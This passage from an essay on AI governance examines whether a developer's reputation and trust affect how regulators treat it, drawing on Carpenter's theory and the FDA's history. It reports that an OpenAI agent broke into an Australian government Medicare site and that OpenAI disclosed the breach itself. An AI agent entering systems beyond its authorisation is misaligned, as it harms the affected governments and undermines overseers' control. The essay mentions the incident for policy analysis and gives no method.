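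Kwon came closest to that subject when he said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions and should have consulted more people about it. So more than two years after signing the Seoul commitments, the company apparently had no settled rule for telling a foreign government that its agent had broken in. The commitments were little help to Australia, because they provide for sharing sensitive details with a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the United States.

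Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have become known without OpenAI's own email. OpenAI therefore lost trust partly because it reported itself, and a competitor that kept quiet about a similar breach would have avoided the criticism at the hearing. Officials should take this into account when another company reports nothing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a developer's agents have broken into a government site, and that the developer would find and report such a breach half the time. If the developer reports nothing, she should lower her estimate only to 0.18.

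Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such breach of Australian government sites. If the official thinks Anthropic would have found and reported such a breach nine times in ten, she should lower her estimate to 0.04. But she would have to take Anthropic's word for how thorough the search was.

OpenAI changed its conduct before any new law required it to. Kwon said the company had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. But Australian officials had seen how a voluntary standard worked in practice and were less willing to rely on the next one. The government began considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would support, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

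### Where a good name might help

Companies with a good reputation might get easier access to governments, even if the law treats them like any other company. Agreements that let government evaluators test models before release could help show whether this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that evaluators would receive versions with reduced safeguards and could test models in classified settings. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* says the purpose is to assess the models' capabilities and security.

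These agreements don't seem to be a reward for a good safety record. The AI Safety Index gave xAI an F two months after the company reached its agreement, and the government had as much reason to test xAI's models as any other company's. Testing a model with reduced safeguards also shows what it can do if those safeguards fail, which officials wouldn't need to know if they believed the company's assurances. Still, the agreements give officials direct experience of the companies, which on Carpenter's theory could help the companies later.

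Invitations to advise are better evidence that companies have an advantage, though not necessarily because they are safe. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to discuss the rules for frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept the rules private. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) confirms that officials reviewed the framework with the companies but wouldn't publish it.

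Carpenter's theory and regulatory capture could each explain that meeting. Officials may have invited companies they already knew, or the companies may have used their influence to get in. Officials also had a simpler reason to meet these companies, which build the models the framework covers. The EU likewise held separate workshops for model providers while experts drafted its code, because the providers would have to follow it. Showing that reputation mattered would require a case where two companies were similar in size and importance, and officials consulted only the one with the better safety record.

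Government purchasing provides little evidence that trust carries over either. Claude's approval for classified military systems showed that the government relied considerably on Anthropic, but it didn't protect the company in its quarrel with the Pentagon. Officials might still be lenient in less visible ways, as American prosecutors seem to have been with socially responsible companies that paid bribes. The Commission has had its powers over AI models only since August 2026, so there are not yet enough fines to compare.

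### Whether verification makes trust unnecessary

Officials who can test models and audit companies may not need to consider which audiences trust a developer. An evaluator can remove a model's safeguards and ask it for help with a pathogen, and the result doesn't depend on the company's popularity. The Medicare breach supports this argument, because a reliable way to detect intrusions would have helped Australia more than a better-founded opinion of OpenAI. Verification also protects honest but unknown companies, which can pass a test before they have had time to earn a reputation.

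But somebody has to decide what to test. Asterisk credits the FDA with what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the ability to define terms such as "safety" and "efficacy" and to decide what counts as evidence for them. The agency took ideas from pharmacology, statistics and clinical medicine and made them requirements. Some drug companies were starting to use randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug, before the FDA insisted on them. An official who reviews a drug today can rely on decades of agreement among researchers about what a good trial looks like.

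Officials who regulate AI have much less agreement to rely on. Anthropic found its own biology tests inconclusive. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code with contributions from more than a thousand participants, and SB 53 drew on a report by academics advising California's governor at his request. The signatories of the White House accord themselves agreed to meet and establish standards.

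Researchers' trust in a company can therefore affect a law even if no official asks them about it. For example, if a company tells the experts drafting a code that a security test is impractical, and they believe it, they may leave the test out. Every regulator who later uses the code will then unknowingly rely on the experts' judgement of the company. Officials can reduce this risk by consulting experts who have no ties to developers, but those experts may know less about what is practical because developers control access to their unreleased models.

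Officials also have to decide which auditors to believe, and the FDA's experience suggests that having companies pay for better checks can make people trust those checks less. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees to fund faster reviews. According to a former official's review in Asterisk, the fees gave the agency far more staff and helped make it the world's fastest reviewer of drugs. The fees also led people to suspect that the agency depended on the industry.

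In 2004 the FDA was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. The fees that drug companies pay the agency may have contributed, but the scandal gave people a more direct reason to lose confidence. An AI auditor that depends on developers' fees would face the same suspicion, and a failure as visible as Vioxx would seem to confirm it.

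Some commitments can't be tested in advance. An auditor can confirm that a company has a written procedure for halting a dangerous model and that its monitoring works today, but she can't test whether its executives would halt a profitable model next year while a competitor went ahead. To judge that, officials have to look at how the executives acted when keeping earlier promises went against their interests, and ask people who know them.
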